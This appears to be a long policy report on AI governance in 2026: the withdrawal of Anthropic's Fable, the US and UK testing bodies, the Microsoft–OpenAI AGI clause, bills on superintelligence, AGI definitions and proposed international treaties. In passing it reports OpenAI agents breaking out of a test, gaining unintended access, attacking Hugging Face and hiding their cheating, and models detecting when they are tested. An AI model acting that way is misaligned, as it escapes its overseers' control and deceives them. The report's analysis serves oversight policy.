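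This is a good argument for a temporary order, but it depends on facts that the government never published. If OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, as Anthropic said, withdrawing only Fable protected almost nobody. The withdrawal also took a useful tool away from the people who fix such flaws, as CEPA points out. The need for speed might excuse a vague letter on the first night, but the government had 18 days to produce a written finding.

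A third view is that an imperfect check is better than none. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and companies can drop their own safety promises. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the June order starts to build a government test for whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which any mandatory system would need. The delay can be short, since the public waited only 13 days for GPT-5.6. Even Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, provided the process is fair, transparent and based on technical facts.

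The new test measures only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The sudden shutdown also damaged foreign customers' trust in American products. The Japanese developer Sakana soon advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare.

The government should have some power to stop a dangerous release, and many of the critics agree. The June letter is harder to defend, because the 72-hour check Rasser proposes would have been nearly as fast and would have shown whether Amazon's warning justified a worldwide shutdown.

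### The government bodies that test models

The United States splits the work of testing models between several agencies, while Britain has one main body, the AI Security Institute.

| Body | Part of | Role | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Commerce Department | Tests models under agreements with developers | No, but the export bureau in the same department has done so |
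| NSA | Pentagon | Decides which models pass the classified hacking threshold | Not under the June order |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Department of Homeland Security | Helps design the hacking tests | Not under the June order |
| AI Security Institute | British government | Tests models and safeguards with developers' cooperation | No |

CAISI has the most relevant experience of the American bodies. It has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But Rasser estimates that it has about 30 staff, has received about $30 million in total since 2024, and spends roughly a tenth as much as its British counterpart. The Commerce Secretary can also dismiss its leaders at will. When a congresswoman asked Kessler whether the export bureau had done its own analysis of Anthropic's models, he said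 that CAISI handled such assessments. The public has not seen an assessment that supports the June letter.

The June order puts the NSA in charge and gives CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role. This makes some sense because the NSA knows a lot about hacking and can handle secret information. But the NSA both helps to set the threshold and judges which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticises the lack of outside validation. CISA should know which power stations and hospitals are most exposed to attack, but the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third. The Treasury, which also helps to run the process, understands threats to banks but lacks wider expertise in AI.

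Britain's AI Security Institute, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before its launch. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic had warned that narrower jailbreaks would exist, so the testers' result and Amazon's finding may both be correct.

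Because the British institute cannot block a release, a company takes less risk by showing it an unfinished model, but the company can also ignore its findings. The institute also depends on American companies for access, and Lutnick's ban on foreign users, read literally, covered the British testers too. Conner says it is unclear whether the August framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the United States could lose the help of a better-funded tester.

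Rasser argues that a government needs both a competent tester and the separate legal power to act on the tester's findings. Britain has only the tester. When the United States used this power in June, it published no test results.

### Why a recall cannot reach downloaded weights

Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours because customers could reach the model only through servers Anthropic controlled. This also let Anthropic fix a jailbreak for all customers at once.

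On 17 July, five weeks after Lutnick's letter, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that people can download and run on their own hardware. According to ChinaTechNews, it had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 and beat them on at least one independent benchmark. These results don't prove that it was as good at hacking, but they suggest that withdrawing a closed model may only briefly keep an ability from becoming widely available.

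Suppose a tester found that Kimi K3 could help criminals attack hospitals. Moonshot could stop offering the model on its own servers and remove the official download, but it could not delete the copies other people had already made. It could publish a safer version, but criminals would have no reason to install it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that anyone with the weights can also weaken the safeguards by training the model further. These limits would also apply to an American open-weight model, even if the developer fully cooperated with a recall.

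Governments can still make an open-weight model harder to use after its release, for example by restricting the companies that host it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July the United States seemed likely to put some Chinese technology companies on a trade blacklist, and that China was considering export limits on its own open-weight models. Such measures might slow the spread of future models, but they would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

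The August framework excludes open-weight models, so they get less review before release than closed models, even though the government can recall only the closed ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* opposes banning open models but argues that developers should reduce the risks of these models in the same way as those of closed ones.

This would be reasonable for American developers, but it would do nothing about Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen models, because Moonshot and Alibaba have little reason to submit to a voluntary American review. Sacks, who had defended the action against Fable in June, called Kimi K3's progress "concerning" in July and warned that other countries would not follow American rules that slowed the United States down, as ChinaTechNews reports. Stricter American reviews could push some customers towards Chinese models.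 But the June shutdown gave customers the same incentive, and a review with a known length would at least let them plan for the delay.

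## AGI as a legal trigger: a contract and two bills

A few documents attach legal consequences to AI becoming as capable as people, or more capable, whereas the American reviews of 2026 dealt with models that companies had already built. One was a contract that Microsoft and OpenAI revised repeatedly before giving up on the idea. The others are two bills in Congress, one that would have the government study superintelligence and one that would make building it punishable by prison.

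### The AGI clause

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed money for computing, so it agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would end once OpenAI reached AGI, as Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's stated mission is to make AGI benefit all of humanity, which would be harder if one company held the right to sell it.

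OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and OpenAI's board decided whether a system met the definition. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, and observers saw the power to declare it as possible leverage for changing the companies' deal. The Charter would not have helped Microsoft much in a dispute, because it does not specify how to measure autonomy or whether "most" work means most jobs, most tasks or most wages.

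In 2023 the companies reportedly agreed that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, according to documents that The Information described and Willison cites.

The profit test was easier to check than the Charter's definition, and it protected Microsoft from losing its rights before a large return was in sight. But profit is a strange measure of intelligence, because a company could make $100 billion from a popular search engine, or lose money in a price war on a system that matches people at everything. The test also concerned the *ability* to generate profits, so somebody would still have had to judge a forecast.

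In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new version of the contract, under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The companies also made less of the contract depend on whether AGI had been reached, and in April 2026 they ended that dependence entirely.

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Until 2032, even after AGI | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
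| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's programming interface | Until AGI | Ended |

The panel would have dealt with the conflict of interest, because OpenAI could no longer decide alone, but it would not have settled what AGI means. OpenAI's announcement named no members and no test, and experts applying the Charter would have faced the same questions as the board. With so much money at stake, the losing side might well have sued.

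In February 2026 the companies said the definition and the process had not changed. Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean the clause is dead. The companies replaced it with calendar dates, which are unrelated to what AI can do, but both sides can plan around them and don't have to convene a panel.

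The clause had already lapsed when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could qualify as AGI, as Axios reports in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. OpenAI does not officially call Astra AGI, as Horne (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*.

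Under the October terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and the panel's confirmation would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. By September, Brockman's remark that AGI had arrived had no such consequence and made good publicity. No regulator had to respond either, because American pre-release review is voluntary and Europe has none, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

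A company that gains money when it reaches AGI has a reason to announce it early. If a law banned AGI, the same executives would have a strong reason to argue that Astra is not AGI, and lawmakers should expect them to do so.

### Attempts to measure AGI

An accepted test for AGI would reduce this problem, and researchers have proposed several candidates. One is Levels of AGI, a Google DeepMind scheme by Morris and colleagues, which rated the chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging". The next level, "Competent", means performing at least as well as the median skilled adult. An "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. To count as general at a given level, a system must reach it on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues thought Competent AGI was closest to what many people had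 meant by "AGI".

The scheme helps organise an argument, but it does not include a list of tasks. Two people could agree about everything Astra can do and still put it on different levels because they chose different tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues supplied a list in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Borrowing from a psychological theory that underlies many intelligence tests, they divide cognition into ten abilities and give each a maximum of 10 points:

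- general knowledge;
- reading and writing;
- mathematics;
- reasoning about new problems;
- working memory;
- storing long-term memories;
- retrieving them;
- vision;
- hearing;
- speed.

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it did not retain what it learned from one conversation to the next. Both models are old by late-2026 standards.

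A law could in principle use such a score, but the total can hide a missing ability. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for storing memories would score 90%, the same as a system that was slightly weak at all ten. Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by not letting strengths offset a serious weakness. The score is also a poor guide to danger. A model that could neither see nor hear would lose 20 points, but it could still break into a computer.

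Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, prefers a lower bar called "Minimal AGI", a system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do, without having to match Einstein. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that in late November he provisionally put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at 65%. He therefore still placed even Minimal AGI in the future nearly three months after Brockman, from a rival laboratory, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era".

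| Definition | Who or what the system must match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | People, at most economically valuable work | Brockman: Astra could qualify |
| Levels of AGI | The median skilled adult, for the Competent level | Chatbots of 2023: one level below |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult, across ten abilities | GPT-4: 27%; GPT-5: 57% |
| Minimal AGI | A typical person | Legg: 65% chance before 2028 |

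These definitions differ in both the tasks they cover and the people they use for comparison. A statute would have to specify both, but the two bills mostly leave that choice to whoever applies them.

### S. 2938: compulsory testing

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, in September 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or that someone could easily modify to have, all of these traits:

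1. It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, including decision-making, learning and adapting.
3. It could potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that might plausibly escape human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

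The second trait requires a system only to match people, so a system that met most definitions of AGI would have it. The bill's other two traits are autonomy and a capacity for self-modification. A system with all three would be a particularly worrying kind of AGI, but it would not need to be smarter than everyone.

Very little in the bill depends on this definition, however. Its duties apply to developers of systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design American nuclear weapons and are used to handling classified work. On request, developers would have to provide code, training data and model weights. The department would try to break the models' safeguards at least as hard as real attackers would, and give each developer a report on the risks it found.

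A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. (In the FRONTIER Act, $1 million a day is the maximum for most violations.) But the bill does not require a model to pass, so a developer that cooperated fully could release one that did badly in every test. The release ban would not apply to internal use, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody.

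The definition of superintelligence matters mainly for planning. The department would have to help Congress assess whether AI systems might reach superintelligence, and develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization", meaning government ownership of the technology or the companies. Within 360 days it would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with proposals on licensing and monitoring AI hardware. It would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

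A rough definition is good enough for this purpose. If officials study a system that turns out to fall just short of superintelligence, at worst they have wasted some time. The bill seems to have made no progress since the day Hawley introduced it, when it was referred to committee. Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

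Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched Astra. They introduced it on 23 September, and the full text is on file as S. 5493. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The bill's definition of superintelligence changed between the announcement and the filed text. In their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar proposed to ban systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Several models already on sale arguably do that, since writing, translation, programming and mathematics are a fairly broad range. The summary would therefore have treated AGI, and perhaps some systems short of AGI, as superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence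 ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the filed text requires a system to *exceed* people in most domains or tasks. That is much closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence.

The bill also has a second definition, which covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

A separate, much broader part of the bill would ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) says the bill lists six such traits, any one of which would trigger the ban. They include being able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and being able to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three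 others: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally.

The pause would start at once and cover systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more, the same figure as the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It would end when the new department was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Developers would then need a federal charter, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. Read literally, the staffing condition would let a president who disliked AI prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

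Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution. The sponsors compare these penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Reason magazine objects that prosecutors could seek the criminal penalties for reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

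The case for the bill rests on the incidents of summer 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out of their test. It also quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and accuses all three of doing nothing meaningful to back them up. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also supports the bill, saying "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

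Others who worry about superintelligence would not go so far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Some in the industry object to a domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would also direct the government to seek such an agreement.

In September, when Republicans controlled Congress, Fortune judged the bill unlikely to pass. Sanders pressed for it again in a Senate speech after the midterm elections, as Giella reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Giella cites a Politico poll which found that about two in three Americans see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The poll is evidence of public worry, but it doesn't establish which systems Congress should ban.

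### Applying the definitions to GPT-6 Astra

Astra is a good test case because the president of the company that made it thinks it may be AGI. The judgements below are rough because no court or agency has interpreted either bill.

| Test in the bill | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| **S. 2938 (all three needed)** | |
| Works autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings | Probably |
| Matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks | Disputed |
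| Could modify itself, escape control and pose unprecedented risks | Unclear |
| **Ban Act, definitions of superintelligence (either is enough)** | |
| Exceeds people in most domains or tasks | Disputed, and harder to meet than "match" |
| Could destroy or disempower humanity | No evidence that it could |
| **Ban Act, five of the precursor traits (any one is enough)** | |
| Automates or greatly accelerates AI research | Probably |
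| Gets round restrictions to hack computers | Almost certainly |
| Helps to design weapons of mass destruction | Unclear |
| Deceives humans | Probably |
| Modifies its own functions | Unclear |

Of the three traits in S. 2938, autonomy is the easiest to show in Astra. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) describes how Astra can move between browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs and carry out jobs with many steps. Office software may not count as an "open-ended environment", but the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 come close to one. Although Astra needed an adapter to get an almost perfect score on them, that score would probably be the relevant one because the bill covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to have a trait.

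Whether Astra has the second trait depends on which humans the bill refers to. Astra's result on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the command-line test, would look poor next to a good systems administrator's, but most people cannot use a command line at all. The bill also mentions learning, and a model that needs extra software to remember what it did a minute ago does not closely resemble a human learner. Brockman could reasonably say that Astra has this trait and Legg that it does not, and the bill's text would not settle the disagreement.

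The third trait combines a very low bar with a very high one. A capable programming model meets the low bar because it could "potentially" rewrite the software around it, or help train its successor, in ways that "could plausibly" weaken human control. The high bar is that this poses "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity". People have argued for years about whether it does, and a definition cannot settle the question.

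So Astra might or might not be superintelligent under S. 2938, but the uncertainty would do little harm because its developer would have the same duties either way.

Under the Ban Act, the uncertainty about superintelligence hardly matters either, because one precursor trait is enough for the ban to apply. If the act became law tomorrow, possessing Astra would very probably be a crime. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's own framework, and the act's sponsors say that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. OpenAI's agents also tried to hide their cheating from the company in July, before Astra's release, and a prosecutor could look for the same behaviour in Astra.

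The sponsors may well intend that, since they want to stop models that companies cannot control. According to their summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to keep a model by removing its ability to hack. This is hard with a good programming model, because finding a flaw to fix takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

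But a bill titled as a ban on superintelligence should not base its most important decision on a list of warning signs. The traits also have no thresholds, so "deceives humans" describes a poker program that bluffs. Engineers facing 20 years in prison would certainly challenge the law, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not make clear what it forbids.

### Whether AGI needs its own tier

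Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that crossing a capability threshold will not bring sudden changes. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone at the first test in 1945 could see that the bomb worked, and its military importance was immediate. But people may not agree that a system was AGI until long after its release, if ever.

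Their second argument is that a new ability has little effect on the economy until companies build products around it, workers learn to use them and organisations change their routines. This took decades with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Governments would therefore be wrong to prepare for an economic shock on the day AGI arrives.

They also separate capability from power, and argue that a system's abilities matter less than what people allow it to do. A mediocre model with full access to a bank's accounts could empty them, while an extremely capable model with no access could not. They therefore think policy should focus on permissions and safeguards instead of on a level of intelligence.

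The history of the AGI clause strongly supports the first argument. Two companies with excellent lawyers, a shared interest in clarity and billions of dollars at stake could not find a lasting definition. Narayanan and Kapoor would also have predicted the months of argument over Astra.

Their economic argument is less reassuring about security. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did the damage from inside OpenAI during a test, so the harm did not depend on businesses adopting them. The distinction between capability and power has a similar weakness. OpenAI had not permitted its agents to leave the test, but they used their capabilities to get access nobody had meant them to have.

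People who want special rules for AGI can reply that governments must write them before AGI exists. Suppose a regulator needs three years to hire staff, develop tests and survive lawsuits, and a dangerous system is two years away. If the government starts now, the system will be without oversight for one year, compared with three if the government waits for it to arrive. A delay that long is realistic, since the EU passed its AI Act in 2024 and will not apply the duties for high-risk systems until the end of 2027.

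This is a good reason to prepare early, but not to make AGI the trigger. Under S. 2938, testing would start as soon as the programme was running, for any developer above a compute threshold, whether or not anyone thought AGI was near. AGI works better as a subject for contingency planning than as a statutory test of whether a system is legal.

The main thing that could change this conclusion is AI speeding up its own development. If each generation of AI systems made the next arrive faster, governments might have months instead of decades to adapt, and a separate tier with stricter rules would make more sense. There is already some evidence of this. Reason cites a METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's role in research and development. AI handles well-specified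 tasks best, so progress on other tasks may be slower.

Even then, lawmakers could regulate automated research without deciding whether the system doing it is AGI. Casar seems to be moving in this direction. In November he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thought it might attract Republicans. The existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, so a narrower bill would need more careful drafting.

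### Triggers based on dangerous abilities

Companies' safety frameworks already use triggers of this kind. A legal version would need to name an ability, set a test and a pass mark, and attach a consequence. For example, Congress could say that if a model breaks into eight of ten realistic company networks without help, its developer must isolate it during tests, protect its weights from theft and screen customers before giving them the full version.

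| Trigger | When can a regulator apply it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AGI or superintelligence | Perhaps only after years of dispute | No agreed definition or test |
| Training compute | Before training begins | Misses small, capable models |
| A specific dangerous ability | Once a trained model is available to test | Misses abilities nobody thought to test |

A specific ability is easier to connect with a remedy than AGI status is. Engineers who know that Astra can break into networks can take several sensible precautions, but they wouldn't know what to do if they learned only that it may be AGI. Different institutions could also test different abilities without needing a theory of general intelligence. For example, intelligence agencies could test for hacking abilities, and the Department of Energy for those related to nuclear weapons.

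Such triggers can also apply to systems in all three tiers. A biological design model that helped someone make a pathogen would be dangerous even if it did everything else poorly. The Ban Act's weapons trait, as Roll Call describes it, might therefore cover some narrow biological models. Controlling access to those models could be sensible, but imprisoning people for possessing a tool that vaccine researchers use would be absurd.

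Testing is the difficult part, because developers may avoid looking for such abilities and some models can detect when they are being tested. Compulsory government testing, as in S. 2938, would help with the first problem but not much with the second.

The legal consequence also has to match how certain the test is. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached its highest level for hacking and released it with safeguards, while the Ban Act would criminally punish its developers for the same ability. A more proportionate law would require stronger containment after a worrying result and let the government block a release if the developer could not provide it. Only people who hid the result or ignored the government's order would face prison, and a court can establish either offense without deciding what counts as AGI.

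## Proposed international agreements on AGI and superintelligence

Those who worry most about AGI and superintelligence usually propose international agreements, because a system that escaped human control could endanger people everywhere, and a ban passed by Congress would not bind a developer in Beijing. The limited reach of national law matters little for hiring software, because a biased résumé ranker used in one country does not reject applicants in another.

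A country that holds back alone may also fall behind. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation*, want governments to prohibit superintelligence but oppose a ban on new data centres in the United States alone, partly because it would weaken the country economically and militarily.

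Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to do the same. He argues in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow both countries. Even if he is right, China would eventually catch up if only the United States stopped. A lasting halt therefore requires an agreement with some way to detect cheating, since each side would do worst if it stopped while the other continued in secret.

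Campaigners have been drafting such agreements for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Two more recent designs are much more detailed.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote a complete treaty of fifteen articles. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers knew how to build it safely, which might take decades.

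The central limit is on training compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned above 10<sup>23</sup> operations |

The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the figure in the American bills. It would have stopped DeepSeek from training R1. Officials could make exceptions for specialised work, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

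The draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a system was superintelligent. This avoids the arguments over definitions that complicate the bills in Congress.

The treaty also limits chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would notice the rule. The number follows from the limits on training. At low numerical precision and half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. They would therefore need

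10<sup>22</sup> ÷ (1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or about a week, to reach the level at which monitoring begins. Reaching the banned level would take a hundred times as long, roughly two years.

A new Coalition Technical Body would run the system. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve each monitored training run in writing before it started, after checking that the code used only techniques from an approved list. Both countries would also use their own satellites and spies, interview AI researchers and offer asylum to whistleblowers. If they suspected a hidden site, they could ask for a "challenge inspection", and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours.

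This last provision has a serious flaw. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters took as their model, has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its own council votes to stop it.

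A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, signatories could take "Protective Actions", which include seizing chips, bombing data centres and sabotage by hacking, even against countries that never signed. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters as it left.

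Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities as a precedent. A threat of such strikes is believable against a small state but much less so against China or the United States, the two countries best placed to cheat, because bombing either could start a nuclear war.

Whether that danger is worth accepting depends mostly on how likely one thinks extinction is. Suppose the treaty halved a 10% chance of extinction but added a 1% chance of nuclear war. Most people who accepted those numbers would sign. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% would not, because the treaty could reduce that risk by at most 0.1 percentage points. The drafters say many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, but these estimates are judgements about a system nobody has built.

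### Why the draft restricts research

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number falls threefold each year. After four years at that rate, a model that now takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 3<sup>4</sup> ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

Sixteen H100s could train it in nine days instead of two years, and nobody would be monitoring them.

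The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose systems and more efficient AI chips. Enforcement might be feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. But tens of thousands of people attend the main AI conferences, and researchers can develop new ideas without a data centre. The drafters admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and it is probably the hardest part of the treaty to win support for.

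Part of the 2025 draft is already out of date. The draft focuses on training because it was then reasonable to assume that running existing models did little to bring superintelligence closer. It warns that a model able to automate much of AI research would require controls on use as well. GPT-6 Astra may already be such a model, and an agreement signed now would have to deal with it.

### AI 2040: Plan A

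Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes what the group thinks governments should do instead. It is also a year-by-year scenario, because the group thinks many policies prove unworkable when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed.

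*Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, describes a story in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. Both countries declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops training new models while negotiations continue. Training then resumes under a joint regime.

From that point, the limit is a cap on AI capability, which both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, they pause at AI that matches the best human experts and use it to work on alignment, which means making AI behave as intended. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, but the pause can last longer if alignment remains unsolved.

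Companies would have to publish their research on training, though conversations with customers would stay private. This is almost the reverse of MIRI's approach. Kokotajlo argues that openness would help safety researchers, expose dangerous practices and let the public see what values a company was building into its models. It would also let dozens of companies catch up, so that no single firm or government controlled the most powerful AI.

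To check for cheating, the two countries would trace chips through sales records and look for data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Those chips would go to licensed data centres, and each country would send auditors to the other's sites. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to prepare. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

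If the deal collapsed, the two sides would destroy the data centres they had built since signing it, so that they did not return to the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Under the proposal, Chinese data centres could be put in Canada and American ones in Mongolia to make the threat of destruction credible.

Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such exposed facilities could tempt a government to strike first, or to destroy them during a false alarm. The comparison with nuclear deterrence supports him. Deterrence is fairly stable because submarines can survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas these data centres would be deliberately easy to destroy.

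| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Fixed caps on training compute, which officials can change | A rising ceiling on capability |
| Length | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades | About a decade, or longer if alignment remains unsolved |
| AI research | Restricted | Published |
| Who inspects | An international body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Each country's auditors, in the other's data centres |
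| After a breach | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes | Destruction of data centres built since the deal |

Plan A could benefit governments more than MIRI's draft, but it also requires more of them. MIRI's draft needs one enormous decision, after which the limits stay in place by default. Under Plan A, two rival governments would have to agree repeatedly on how fast to raise the ceiling, and each would have an incentive to argue that its own companies were ready. The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Even if it did, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

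### How inspectors could check chips

Both designs depend on hardware because it is the part of AI development that inspectors can see. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising means of checking what developers do. Inspectors would have to find the chips, confirm that they had not been moved and determine what they were used for.

Finding the largest data centres is easy, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. Sites with fewer than about 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Once inspectors know where a site is, they can count the chips and install cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says such visits could begin immediately. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive, but the technology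 is immature and a determined government might tamper with it.

It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. With the methods of 2025, training required much faster connections between chips than answering users' questions did, so inspectors could fit slow cables that made large-scale training impractical. This difference may be shrinking, because training reasoning models now also involves generating many answers.

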